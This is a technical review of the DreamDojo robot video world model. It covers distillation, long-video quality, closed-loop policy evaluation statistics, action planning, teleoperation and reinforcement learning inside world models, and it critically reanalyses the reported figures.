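$x_\tau$ is a clip from the student with noise added, and $\theta$ are the student's weights. Each $s$ is a score, the direction in which to change the noisy clip to make it more probable. A diffusion model can estimate this direction because it has learned to turn noise into likely clips. The "real" score comes from the teacher and points toward clips more typical of the teacher. The "fake" score comes from a third network, trained on the student's output, and points toward clips more typical of the student. Training moves the student's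 clips along the real score and against the fake one.

Suppose the clips differ only in where a cup stands. Its distance from the table's edge follows a bell curve centred on 10 cm in the teacher's clips and 12 cm in the student's, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in both. For a cup $x$ cm from the edge, ignoring the added noise, the real score is $10-x$ and the fake score is $12-x$. The real score minus the fake score is −2 for every cup, so training moves all the student's cups towards the edge until the curves match. With the real score alone, training would push every cup to exactly 10 cm, and the student would lose the teacher's variety.

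The loss formula in the DreamDojo paper seems to have the teacher and student the wrong way round. The paper's gradient is that of $D_{KL}(p_{\text{student}}\|p_{\text{teacher}})$, the order Huang and colleagues use. The two orders penalize different errors. If a pushed bottle tips over in 10 percent of the teacher's clips and in none of the student's, the divergence is infinite in the formula's order but only $\ln(1/0.9)\approx0.11$ in the other. A student trained with the paper's gradient can therefore drop rare outcomes with little penalty, which is a drawback in a simulator. Gao and colleagues don't report whether this happens.

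### Training on the student's own mistakes

When the student now draws a cup too wide, it generates the next frames from that cup, and the teacher's score shows how to make the resulting clip more plausible. This trains the student to continue from flawed frames without making them worse.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator, using VBench, an automatic video benchmark where higher scores are better. When the models generated three latent frames at a time, Self Forcing scored 84.31, and teacher forcing with the same distribution matching loss scored 82.32. When they generated one at a time, which made them reuse their own output more often, Self Forcing barely changed, at 84.26, while teacher forcing fell to 78.12. This is good evidence for the method, and DreamDojo's student also generates one latent frame at a time.

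The teacher works with 13 frames, but a student trained only on rollouts of that length would never be trained on the errors that build up later. Gao and colleagues therefore have the student generate between 13 and 49 frames, chosen at random, and apply the loss to the last 13. In the longer rollouts, the frames the teacher scores come after several seconds of the student's own output. This stage takes 3,000 iterations with a batch size of 64.

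Longer rollouts also help with the first latent frame, which differs from the rest because it holds only one video frame. Huang and colleagues found that videos flickered badly once this frame dropped out of the cache, unless the model had trained without access to it. In DreamDojo's longer rollouts, the first latent frame leaves the 12-frame window well before the end, so the student also trains without it.

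There are still two reasons to expect drift. The teacher sees only 13 frames, so it can penalize a cup that looks wrong but can't compare it with how the cup looked three seconds earlier. Huang and colleagues also block corrections from passing back into earlier frames to save memory, as does the version of the method in *Connected Self Forcing* (2026). If Gao and colleagues kept this shortcut, the student can learn to repair errors inherited from earlier frames, but it can't learn from a later failure to avoid generating the frame that caused it.

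*Rolling Forcing* reports that errors accumulate severely when Self Forcing runs beyond its training length. According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), colour shifts and blur appear even after training removes the mismatch, so exposure bias can't be the only cause. Gao and colleagues don't compare their student with one trained only on 13-frame rollouts, so it's hard to tell how much the longer rollouts help.

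### Quality over one minute

To test the student on long videos, Gao and colleagues had both models generate 600 frames of the GR-1 robot doing tasks with several stages. That is one minute of video, about 12 times as long as the longest training rollout.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second on one H100 | 2.72 | 10.81 |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 14.086 | 13.146 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.442 | 0.379 |
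| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.412 | 0.485 |
| Frames generated at a time | 12 | 4 |
| Frames of context | 1 | 12 |

At these speeds, the teacher needs about 3 minutes and 41 seconds for the minute of video, and the student needs 56 seconds.

The student is worse on all three quality measures. Its PSNR is 0.94 dB lower, which means about 24 percent more squared error, and its LPIPS is 18 percent higher. For comparison, training on human video raised the full 2B model's PSNR by about half a decibel on the shorter tests.

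Gao and colleagues write in their introduction that people can interact with the student for more than a minute "without degradation", but in the caption to these results they write "minor degradation". The first phrase is wrong if it means that distillation doesn't reduce quality. It could also mean that the picture doesn't get worse as the minute goes on. These scores can't show whether this is true, because each is an average over the whole video. Scores for each ten-second stretch would be more informative.

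On videos of 49 frames, the distilled model's PSNR is 0.38 to 1.10 dB below that of the full 2B model, depending on the test set. The gap over a minute falls within that range, so most of it may appear early on rather than build up over time. But the test sets differ, and PSNR becomes less informative when both videos are far from the real one. Even the full model's typical pixel error over the minute is about 50 on a scale of 0 to 255, roughly twice its error on the short In-lab Eval videos. Some of that error is unavoidable, since a small difference in how an object lands can change what happens afterward.

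### How context helps with hidden objects

The student has one clear advantage over its teacher, which is that it can draw on the 12 latest frames, while the teacher starts each batch from a single frame. Suppose the robot's arm passes in front of a red cup just as the teacher finishes a batch. The cup is hidden in the frame that starts the next batch, so when the arm moves away, the cup may come back a different colour or not at all. Some of the student's 12 frames still show the cup. Those frames also show how fast an object is moving.

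Gao and colleagues show examples in which the student restores hidden objects and the teacher doesn't, and they report that the student is also more reliable when the camera shifts. They picked these examples themselves and give no score for the effect. Twelve frames cover only about 1.2 seconds, so the student could still fail to restore an object that an arm hides for longer.

### How much of the pretraining survives

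Distillation used only GR-1 data, which raises the question of whether the student keeps what its teacher learned from human video. Gao and colleagues distilled two teachers, one with human-video pretraining and one without. The table gives PSNR for both students, next to the earlier scores for the full 2B model and its baseline:

| Test set | Full model, no human video | Full model, human video | Student, no human video | Student, human video |
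|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-lab Eval | 20.576 | 21.114 | 20.304 | 20.733 |
| EgoDex Eval | 19.952 | 20.411 | 19.119 | 19.313 |
| DreamDojo-HV Eval | 18.274 | 18.813 | 17.869 | 18.195 |
| Counterfactual Eval | 20.472 | 20.907 | 19.782 | 19.891 |

The student with human-video pretraining has the higher PSNR on every set, so some of the benefit of pretraining remains after distillation. But the average gain is 0.26 dB, about half the 0.49 dB gain in the full models. This comparison is rough, because the teachers may have had a different amount of post-training from the full models in the table.

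Gao and colleagues describe the pretrained student as "consistently better", which is true of PSNR but not of every measure. On Counterfactual Eval, the test that matters most for simulating a policy's misses, its PSNR lead is only 0.11 dB, its SSIM is lower (0.746 against 0.758) and its LPIPS is slightly worse (0.234 against 0.232). On every set except In-lab Eval, the pretrained student also has a lower PSNR than the full model without human video, so distillation lowers PSNR on those sets by more than pretraining raises it.

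### Faster models later in 2026

Gao and colleagues expected better engineering to make DreamDojo much faster, and Nvidia's later work supports this. Nvidia reports that FlashDreams, its software library for running such models, makes Self Forcing 2.12 times as fast.

*NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Nvidia, 2026) describes a surgical-robot simulator that uses the library. Like DreamDojo, the simulator builds on the 2B version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 and uses a warm-up followed by Self Forcing. It needs as few as two denoising steps and runs at about 160 frames per second, compared with roughly ten for the full surgical model. Nvidia lengthened the teacher's clips from 12 to 72 frames during training, so this teacher can assess much longer videos than DreamDojo's can. The released version covers only tabletop suturing with one type of robot.

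Wang and colleagues deal with drift differently in their Interactive World Simulator. They add a little noise to the earlier frames during training, which prepares the model for imperfect input without having it generate whole rollouts. Their model runs at 15 frames per second on a consumer graphics card, and they report stable video for more than ten minutes, far longer than DreamDojo's one-minute test. However, they trained on a moderate amount of data from particular tasks and did not aim for DreamDojo's range of objects.

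*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, by Wang, Chou and colleagues, describes a model that predicts a 3D scene instead of video frames. The model can show that scene from any camera position at more than 50 frames per second.

On 5 November, Nvidia (2026) announced its Cosmos 3 models for interactive simulation in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*. All four have 16 billion parameters, and the distilled ones use four denoising steps. Sim-Bimanual simulates two-armed robots from their joint values. With Sim-Transfer, a physics engine computes the contacts and the model generates only the camera images, as O'Shei (2026) explains in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*. The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR gives the models' speeds in *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026).

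The table includes resolutions where they are available:

| Model | Frames per second | Hardware (one chip or card) | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B, distilled | 10.81 | H100 | 640 × 480 |
| Interactive World Simulator | 15 | RTX 4090 | – |
| Cosmos-H-Dreams | about 160 | RTX PRO 6000 | – |
| 3D World Simulator | more than 50 | RTX 5090 | – |
| Cosmos 3 Sim-Transfer | 15.85 | GB200 | – |
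| Cosmos 3 Sim-Bimanual | 48.1 | GB300 | 640 × 352 |

These figures aren't a fair ranking of the models, because the hardware and tasks differ. Sim-Bimanual generates 4.4 times as many frames per second as DreamDojo, but only about 3.3 times as many pixels, because its frames are smaller. It also has eight times as many parameters and runs on a newer chip.

Speeding up the model lowered output quality in Cosmos 3 too. PyTorchKR reports that Sim-Auto, the fast driving model, scores worse on image and video quality than the slower model it came from. It scores below even an earlier generation on video quality and on agreement between its cameras. According to the same article, Nvidia's technical report does not settle whether the fast models are good enough for training and evaluating policies.

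## Testing robot policies inside the model

A developer can compare several versions of a policy by running them in DreamDojo instead of on a robot. Each run starts from a real image, and the policy alternates with DreamDojo until the time is up. A person or another program then scores the generated video.

Researchers call this closed-loop evaluation, because the policy reacts to what the model generates. Only the starting image is real. An 80-second test at ten frames per second takes about 67 batches of 12 frames, so errors have plenty of time to build up and affect what the policy does next. If the gripper would miss a mango in reality but the video shows it holding one, the policy will carry the imaginary mango to the bag, and the scorer will count it.

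The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) has an easier task. It generates videos from commands that six policies had already issued in 90 matched sessions on real robots, so a wrong frame can't change the commands that follow. GPT-5 then judges the videos. Because the commands must first be recorded on a real robot, this kind of test can't replace real trials of a new policy.

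### The fruit-packing experiment

Gao and colleagues tried closed-loop evaluation on one task, in which an AgiBot robot picks up fruit from a table and puts it in a bag. They trained the policy, a variant of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, on a fruit-packing dataset and post-trained the 2B version of DreamDojo on the same data.

They then took several checkpoints, copies of the policy saved at different points in training. They ran each checkpoint on the real robot in 20 scenes, with pears, mangos, bananas and starfruit in various combinations and positions, for about 80 seconds per scene. They also ran it in DreamDojo from the same 20 starting images. People scored the generated videos by the same criteria as the real runs. Five fruits in the bag counted as 100 percent, and the final score was the average over the 20 scenes.

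Gao and colleagues call this score a success rate, but it gives partial credit. Each packed fruit is worth 20 percent of one scene, or one point of the final score, so a policy that always packs four of the five fruits gets 80 percent without ever finishing the job.

### Two measures of agreement

The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If checkpoint $i$ has a real success rate $x_i$ and a simulated one $y_i$, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, then

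$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is large and positive when checkpoints that score above average on the robot also score above average in the simulator. The bottom scales the result to between −1 and 1.

Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) measures mistakes in the ranking. For every pair that the simulator puts in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between their real success rates. MMRV takes each checkpoint's worst penalty and averages these over all $N$ checkpoints:

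$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j\; |x_i-x_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(y_i<y_j)\neq(x_i<x_j)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the simulator gets the order wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose three checkpoints succeed 40, 50 and 80 percent of the time in reality, and the simulator swaps the first two. Those two each get a penalty of 0.10 and the third gets none, so the MMRV is about 0.067. Swapping two nearly equal checkpoints adds little to the MMRV, which is sensible because a developer loses little by choosing the wrong one.

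Gao and colleagues report $r=0.995$ and an MMRV of 0.003, both close to perfect. They mention "different checkpoints" but don't state in the text how many. If there were six, a single swapped pair one point apart would give an MMRV of 0.003, and one point is one fruit out of a possible hundred.

### Why 0.995 is less impressive than it looks

The result shows that DreamDojo can rank versions of a policy on a task it was trained for. This is a success, because a model that showed every attempt working would have given every version the same score. But the test covers one task and one type of policy, and the policy and the simulator learned from the same recordings, so DreamDojo had already been trained on the fruit, the table and most of the arm's movements. A company with a new task would have to collect similar recordings before it could expect similar results.

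The experiment also has no baseline. Gao and colleagues don't report how well Cosmos-Predict2.5 would have ranked the same checkpoints after the same robot training, so the 0.995 isn't evidence that the 44,000 hours of human video helped.

Even a very high correlation is imprecise when it is estimated from only a few points. If five checkpoints give a correlation of 0.995, the 95 percent confidence interval extends down to 0.92. With four checkpoints, it extends down to about 0.78.

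The correlation also depends on how much the checkpoints differ. Suppose the simulator's success rates are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 0.98. If they have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation will be about 0.71. Checkpoints from one training run can range from nearly useless to quite good, and almost any decent simulator could rank those, but choosing between two finished policies is harder.

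For comparison, *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran five policies twice in the same physics-based simulator, from the same starting scenes. Within each task, the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.942 on average. Even a perfect copy of that simulator would therefore be unlikely to reach 0.995 in that test. This suggests that the fruit-packing checkpoints differed widely in skill, or that the 0.995 was partly luck.

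Human scoring also adds some uncertainty. Generated video can be blurry at the moment a fruit drops into the bag or beside it. Gao and colleagues don't say whether the scorers knew which checkpoint they were watching or how often two scorers agreed.

### A perfect correlation with the wrong success rates

Neither measure depends on whether the simulated success rates are correct. The following numbers are invented. One simulator adds 15 points to every real success rate, and the other halves the rate and adds 35:

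| Policy | Real success | Simulator that adds 15 | Simulator that halves and adds 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| B | 25% | 40% | 47.5% |
| C | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| D | 55% | 70% | 62.5% |

Adding 15 points to every rate leaves the differences from the average unchanged, at −22.5, −7.5, 7.5 and 22.5 points, and the other simulator halves them. Either way the points stay on a straight line, so both simulators have a correlation of exactly 1 with the real rates. Both also have an MMRV of 0. But a company that requires a success rate of at least 50 percent would approve policy C based on either simulator, and policy C actually fails 60 percent of the time.

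Gao and colleagues acknowledge that DreamDojo's success rates are often higher than the real ones, and they attribute this to its limited ability to generate subtle failures. They don't say how much higher. So the fruit-packing result supports using DreamDojo to choose the best checkpoint, but not to decide whether that checkpoint is good enough to use.

Other video world models have the same tendency. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two models made tasks easier for the policies than they were on the real robot. *DreamFAR* (2026) also reports inflated scores, and in one T-shirt-folding episode the simulated robot reached each stage of the fold 5 to 10 seconds before the real one.

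The inflation tends to be worst for the weakest policies, because they have more failures for the model to turn into successes. A developer therefore can't just measure it with a few real trials and subtract the same amount from every policy's score. *ProWorld* (2026) gives a fitted line for one version of its model, $y=0.76x+18.41$, where $x$ is the real success rate and $y$ the simulated one, both in percent. A policy that really succeeds 10 percent of the time gets about 26 percent in simulation, while one that succeeds 80 percent of the time gets about 79. Adding recordings of failures to the training data changed the line to $y=0.82x+10.53$, which lowers the first policy's simulated rate to about 19 percent.

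*DreamTrue* (2026) traces its baseline model's inflated success rates to failed grasps that the model showed as completed tasks. Further training on counterfactual actions cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

Simulators can also underestimate how well policies perform. *DREAM* (2026) tests a simulation reconstructed from a real scene, using three policies on a fruit-packing task. The correlation was 0.99 and the MMRV was zero, yet two of the three policies did noticeably worse in the simulation than on the robot. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports the average error along with the correlation, as every such test should. Its model's success rates were off by 2.8 points on average. The comparison model had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points.

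### What a single camera rules out

DreamDojo generates video from a single camera view. Many of the best current policies use several cameras, often including one on the robot's wrist, which shows the gap between the fingers and the object when the arm blocks the main view. These policies can't run normally in DreamDojo because some of their inputs are missing.

Gao and colleagues got around this by training a GR00T N1.5 variant that uses one camera and no measurements of the robot's joints. That works for an experiment, but a developer wants to test the policy that will run on the robot. A single-camera version may fail where the full one succeeds, so its score could be misleading even if DreamDojo's video were perfect. Zhang and colleagues also gave their policies a single view, and zeroed or masked any wrist-camera inputs.

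The model has to generate the camera views together. If DreamDojo ran separately for each camera, one video could show the gripper holding a pear while another showed the pear on the table. *ProWorld* generates the views together and also gives the policy information about the robot's joints.

The missing views affect scoring too. If the robot's hand hides the bag, the scorer can't check from another angle whether the fruit went in.

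### How long one evaluation takes

Twenty scenes of 80 seconds at ten frames per second come to 16,000 frames per checkpoint. These are rough times for generating them, without the policy's own computing time:

| | One H100 | Twenty H100s, one scene each |
|---|---|---|
| Full 2B model (2.72 frames per second) | 98 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Distilled model (10.81 frames per second) | 25 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
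| Real robot | 27 minutes, plus resets | – |

On a single chip, the full model is much slower than the robot it replaces, while the distilled model is about as fast. But Gao and colleagues describe the simulator in this experiment as the post-trained 2B model and don't report a correlation for the distilled one. Since distillation lowers video quality, the 0.995 correlation may not hold for the distilled model.

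Scoring also takes time. Each checkpoint produces about 27 minutes of video, and a person watching at normal speed would take as long as the robot. Evaluating hundreds of checkpoints would therefore require automatic scoring, which adds its own errors.

### AFFECT

Later tests of DreamDojo found much weaker agreement. *Learning What Actions Change*, from November 2026, reported correlations of at most 0.468 for the model after ordinary training. Adding a loss called AFFECT raised them on all three of the paper's robots.

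Ordinary training rewards a model for reproducing recorded videos, which gives little weight to small changes in the commands. Moving the gripper one centimetre to the left may change only a few pixels at first, even if it determines whether the robot grasps a cube.

AFFECT uses a log of the random noise that the researchers added to the robot's commands. During training, the world model generates its own video from the same starting image and commands as each recording. The program then compares how strongly the recorded and generated videos vary with the noise:

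$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFFECT}}=\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[g_i\,(\phi_j(O)-\phi_j(\hat O))\big]}{s_{ij}}\right)^2$$

Here $O$ is the recorded video and $\hat O$ the generated one. Each $g_i$ is a simple summary of the noise, such as its total for one joint, shifted to average zero. Each $\phi_j$ is a simple summary of how the video changes, and $s_{ij}$ is a fixed scale that stops any one pair from dominating the sum.

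Suppose that in the recordings, pushing the gripper one centimetre further moves a cube one centimetre further on average. A model that doesn't move the cube any further gets the same penalty as one that moves it two centimetres further. If the model moves the cube one centimetre the wrong way, the penalty is four times as large. A model that makes the whole scene slightly too dark gets no penalty from this loss, because the darkness doesn't depend on the noise.

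AFFECT also raised Cosmos 3's correlation from 0.425 to 0.583 on the Franka arm, from 0.298 to 0.694 on ALOHA-2 and from 0.091 to 0.334 on the UR5e. In a separate check on Cosmos 3, the researchers shuffled the noise records so they no longer matched the videos. Video quality fell below that of the model without the added loss, so the benefit depends on matching each disturbance to its outcome.

If each checkpoint ran both tasks, every correlation comes from only eight points, and each success rate probably comes from 12 episodes. The 95 percent interval for DreamDojo's correlation on the Franka arm runs from about −0.35 to 0.88 without AFFECT and from 0.19 to 0.96 with it. The size of the improvement is therefore unclear, but the correlation rose for both models on all three robots, which is unlikely to be chance.

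The scoring rules may also have contributed. People counted a success only if it was clear and the object stayed visible throughout. If the cube briefly disappears from the model's video, the trial counts as a failure, even if the model predicted the grasp correctly.

### Other tests, including a negative result

The table compares the fruit-packing result with later ones. A "point" is usually one policy on one task.

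| World model and source of the result | Compared with | Points | Pearson $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, Gao and colleagues | Real AgiBot | – | 0.995 |
| DreamDojo with AFFECT, *Learning What Actions Change* | Real Franka | 8 | 0.790 |
| DreamDojo, Zhang and colleagues | RoboTwin simulator | 5 per task | −0.307 |
| *PrimeSim* | LIBERO simulator | 8 | 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (recorded commands) | Real robots | 6 | 0.983 |
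| *ProWorld* | Real robot | 12 | 0.95 |
| *DreamFAR* | Real robot | 6 | 0.71 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the models, since the tasks and policies differ. For instance, the policies in the *PrimeSim* test had success rates from 29 to 85 percent, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

The most worrying result for DreamDojo comes from Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned it for 60,000 steps on expert demonstrations, then ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks with 50 episodes each. Policies that did better in the reference simulator tended to do slightly worse in DreamDojo, with a correlation of −0.307. This was the lowest correlation among the seven world models tested, though the other six also did poorly, ranging from −0.083 to 0.597.

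DreamDojo also greatly overestimated the failure rate in one task from LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. The robot had to put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket. It failed to grasp the soup in 18 to 36 percent of the reference episodes, depending on the policy, but in 98 to 100 percent of the DreamDojo episodes. DreamDojo's errors can therefore lower success rates as well as raise them, so a developer can't correct for them by lowering every score.

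These simulated scenes look quite different from DreamDojo's real-world training footage, so it may do better on real robots. The shortage of failures in expert demonstrations could also explain part of the gap. Gao and colleagues suggest training on policy rollouts, which would include the mistakes that policies make. Until that works reliably, anyone using DreamDojo for a new task needs to run several policies on the real robot first and check that their ranking matches the one from DreamDojo.

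## Choosing actions, remote control and training inside the model

A developer can also use DreamDojo while a robot is working, to compare possible movements before the robot makes one. Gao and colleagues tested this use, known as model-based planning, on a real robot. They also demonstrated live teleoperation of a simulated robot, but didn't measure how useful it is. They didn't train a policy inside DreamDojo, although press reports have described it as a model for training robots. The evidence on that use comes from other world models.

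### Planning with five checkpoints

For planning, Gao and colleagues returned to the fruit-packing task, this time with 10 scenes. The robot repeats four steps:

1. Five checkpoints of the policy receive the current camera image, and each proposes a series of commands.
2. The distilled 2B model generates a video of each proposal, with all five in one batch.
3. A value model estimates from each video how close the robot would be to finishing its current subtask.
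4. The robot carries out the proposal with the best estimate.

The value model takes clips of four frames as input. DINOv2, an image network from Meta whose weights stay frozen, turns each frame into a list of features. A trained module then combines the four lists into an estimate of the time left in the current subtask. Its training labels come from text annotations that divide each recording into subtasks, such as picking up a pear. If a clip is $n$ time steps from the end of its subtask, and the longest subtask in the data takes $N$ steps, the correct value is $n/N$, so lower is better.

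The program moves the four-frame window along the video one frame at a time, so a 13-frame video, for example, has ten clips. It averages the estimates up to the point where they start to rise. If one proposal gets the pear into the robot's hand halfway through the video, the estimate falls almost to zero and then jumps because the next subtask has just begun. Without the cut-off, that jump would count against the proposal that finished the subtask first.

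### How much planning helped

Gao and colleagues tried this with two groups of checkpoints. They write that planning "improves the success rate by 17%" over the best single checkpoint in the group with the larger differences in performance. In that group, planning also nearly doubled the success rate compared with picking proposals at random.

The DreamDojo paper doesn't specify whether the 17 percent is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. The scoring suggests that it is relative. If each of the 10 scenes ran once and each fruit was worth 20 percent of a scene, as in the evaluation experiment, every success rate would be a multiple of 2 points, so a difference of 17 points would be impossible. A relative gain of about 17 percent would be possible, for example if planning raised the number of packed fruits from 24 to 28 out of 50, or from 48 to 56 percent. The figure could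 still be in percentage points if the researchers ran the scenes more than once or changed the scoring.

Either way, the sample is too small to establish a gain of this size. Even if all 50 fruits counted as independent trials, the margin of error on the difference between two success rates near 50 percent would be about 20 percentage points. The comparison is demanding, though, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which checkpoint was best.

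The near doubling is less impressive than it sounds because it is a gain over picking at random. Random picking gives weak checkpoints as much influence as strong ones, and it can make the robot start towards the pear under one checkpoint and then turn to the banana under another. The second group consisted mainly of checkpoints that had finished improving, and Gao and colleagues report a smaller but still nearly twofold gain there, apparently also over random picks. If those checkpoints were about equally good, picking at random should have done roughly as well as using any one of them, unless switching between them did harm.

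Planning also adds a delay, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge but don't quantify. If each proposal covers 12 frames, the distilled model has to generate 60 frames for the five videos. This would take about 5.6 seconds on an H100 if it generated the videos one after another. Batching them should shorten this, but a robot that stops to compute before each movement would still be slow.

### An outside test on delicate tasks

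*DreamAvoid* (2026), by researchers in Hong Kong and at Northwestern University, provides better evidence that DreamDojo can help to choose actions. The researchers first tested whether its videos help to predict failure. They asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to predict, from the moment just before contact, the outcomes of 40 recorded attempts to plug in a charger, 22 of which had failed. Given the upcoming joint commands as text, Gemini was right 57.5 percent of the time, hardly better than the 55 percent it would have scored by always predicting failure. Given DreamDojo's video of what the same commands would do, it was right 80 percent of the time, though it missed six of the failures.

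A distilled DreamDojo then helped a robot with four delicate tasks: fitting a sleeve on a cup, plugging in a charger, opening a cap and inserting a screw. The policy π0.5 controls the robot most of the time. When a small network detects that a critical moment is close, the policy proposes eight series of commands, with added noise to make them differ. DreamDojo predicts the outcome of each series, a value model scores the outcomes, and the robot carries out the series with the highest score.

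| Method | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 48.8% |
| Random choice among the noisy proposals | 45.0% |
| GPC-Rank, an earlier planning method | 54.4% |
| DreamDojo and value model trained on demonstrations only | 66.9% |
| The same, with failures and near misses added | 72.5% |

The main comparison uses 160 trials per method, which gives the gain of nearly 24 points over π0.5 a margin of error of about 10 points. That gain is very unlikely to be chance, but the 5.6-point gain from adding failures could be. The benefit also varied by task, with success rising from 47.5 to 90 percent on the cup sleeve but only from 62.5 to 67.5 percent on the charger.

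The poor result for random choice shows that extra proposals don't help without scoring. It is harder to tell how much of the gain depends on DreamDojo, because GPC-Rank uses a different world model but also intervenes at every decision and ranks the proposals differently.

Planning only at critical moments keeps the delay tolerable. The robot needed one to three interventions per attempt, and the researchers estimate the total computing time at 2.7 to 7.3 seconds, compared with 8.3 to 13.9 seconds for GPC-Rank.

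### Remote control of a virtual robot

For live teleoperation, Gao and colleagues ran DreamDojo-2B on a desktop computer with one RTX 5090 graphics card and a PICO virtual-reality controller. The controller captured a person's upper-body movements, the computer turned them into commands for the G1 humanoid, and DreamDojo generated what the robot's camera would show. The researchers report that this ran in real time, and they published sample videos.

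That is a technical achievement, since the operator needed neither a robot nor a data-centre chip. But Gao and colleagues do not report the frame rate on the RTX 5090, the delay between the operator's movement and the picture, or how often the operator completed a task. Their measurements of the distilled model's quality also come from a different robot, the GR-1.

Some delay is unavoidable because the distilled model needs four commands at a time. Collecting them takes 0.4 seconds, and generating the frames takes another 0.37 seconds on an H100. The operator would see the effect of the first command about three quarters of a second after giving it. People can move a box with that delay, but it makes catching a rolling ball very difficult.

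The obvious use of remote control inside the model would be to record demonstrations without a robot, in any room someone has photographed. Gao and colleagues give no measure of how useful such recordings would be. If the operator's hand misses a cup and the model shows the cup rising anyway, a policy trained on the recording learns a motion that misses the cup. A proper test would be to train one policy on virtual demonstrations and another on the same number of real ones, then compare the two on a robot.

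A more modest use for this kind of control is finding a world model's errors, which doesn't require accurate video. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), people explored a different world model of the G1 through a Pico headset, looking for situations that it simulated badly. The researchers then recorded more data in those situations on the real robot and trained the model further.

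### How a policy trains inside a world model

Reinforcement learning in a world model starts with the same loop as policy evaluation. A reward model then scores each finished video, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training makes the policy more likely to choose the actions in high-scoring videos.

Several of the 2026 systems use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares rollouts from the same starting point. If rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ gets reward $R_i$, its advantage is usually

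$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The action at step $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$m_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\hat A_i\,\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_i\ge 0\\ \hat A_i\,\max(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_i<0\end{cases}$$

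The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the action under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Limits on the ratio remove the incentive to change the action's probability by more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ in one update. Training averages the steps' contributions over each rollout, ignoring any steps after the first success, then averages over the group and adjusts the policy to raise the result.

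This objective does not depend on whether the video is correct. If one of the two successes was really a miss that the model showed as a grasp, training makes that miss more likely. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that a policy can learn behaviour that works only inside the model.

An invented example shows why this is a bigger problem for training than for evaluation. Suppose a careful grasp works 80 percent of the time in both reality and the model, while a careless lunge works 20 percent of the time in reality but 90 percent in the model. A policy that lunges in one attempt out of 20 scores 80.5 percent in the model and 77 percent in reality, so the model looks accurate. Reinforcement learning in the model then pushes the policy toward lunging, because lunging scores higher there. Eventually the policy always lunges, and it scores 90 percent in the model but 20 percent on the robot.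 A high correlation like the 0.995 from the fruit-packing test therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to train in.

### WoVR and other ways to limit exploitation

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around this problem. Its world model always keeps the first real image as an input, which reduces drift. Many rollouts start from a recorded moment just before something important happens, especially one where the policy tends to fail, so the model has less time to make errors beforehand. After a first round of training, the researchers also run the improved policy in the real environment and use those recordings to update the world model, because the policy now does things the model has rarely seen.

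The WoVR paper compares its method with WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies in a video world model but lacks these safeguards. The table gives average success rates. The "lightly trained" policy learned from one demonstration per task before reinforcement learning.

| | LIBERO, lightly trained | LIBERO, fully trained | Real Franka arm | Real AgileX Piper arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 88.1% | 51.1% | 15.5% |
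| Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 89.7% | – | – |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 92.4% | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 28.9% |

Every method was limited to 2,500 LIBERO episodes per group of tasks. Training directly in LIBERO uses these up quickly, while a world model can learn from them and then generate many more. The results on real robots matter most. With 90 trials per method on each arm, the 29-point gain on the Franka is clearly more than chance, while the 13-point gain on the Piper is only just outside the margin of error. These were fairly simple tabletop tasks, and the Piper still failed most of the time.

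With *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the system in October to several cameras and longer tasks. They split a long task into stages and train the policy on each from its own starting point, so that errors from the first stage don't spoil practice on the last. Success on a four-stage phone-packaging task rose from 30 to 75 percent, and the average gain over six real-robot tasks was 16.7 percentage points. They also found jerky exploration makes the model's predictions worse, so they smoothed the random variations in the policy's commands.

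Policies that score well by exploiting the world model's errors can also help improve it. *Coupled Local and Global World Models* used reinforcement learning to find such policies, ran them on the real robot, and trained the world model on what happened. It did seven rounds of this targeted collection for the G1. This needs robot time and some care, since a policy that has learned to exploit a simulator may do something odd with a real arm.

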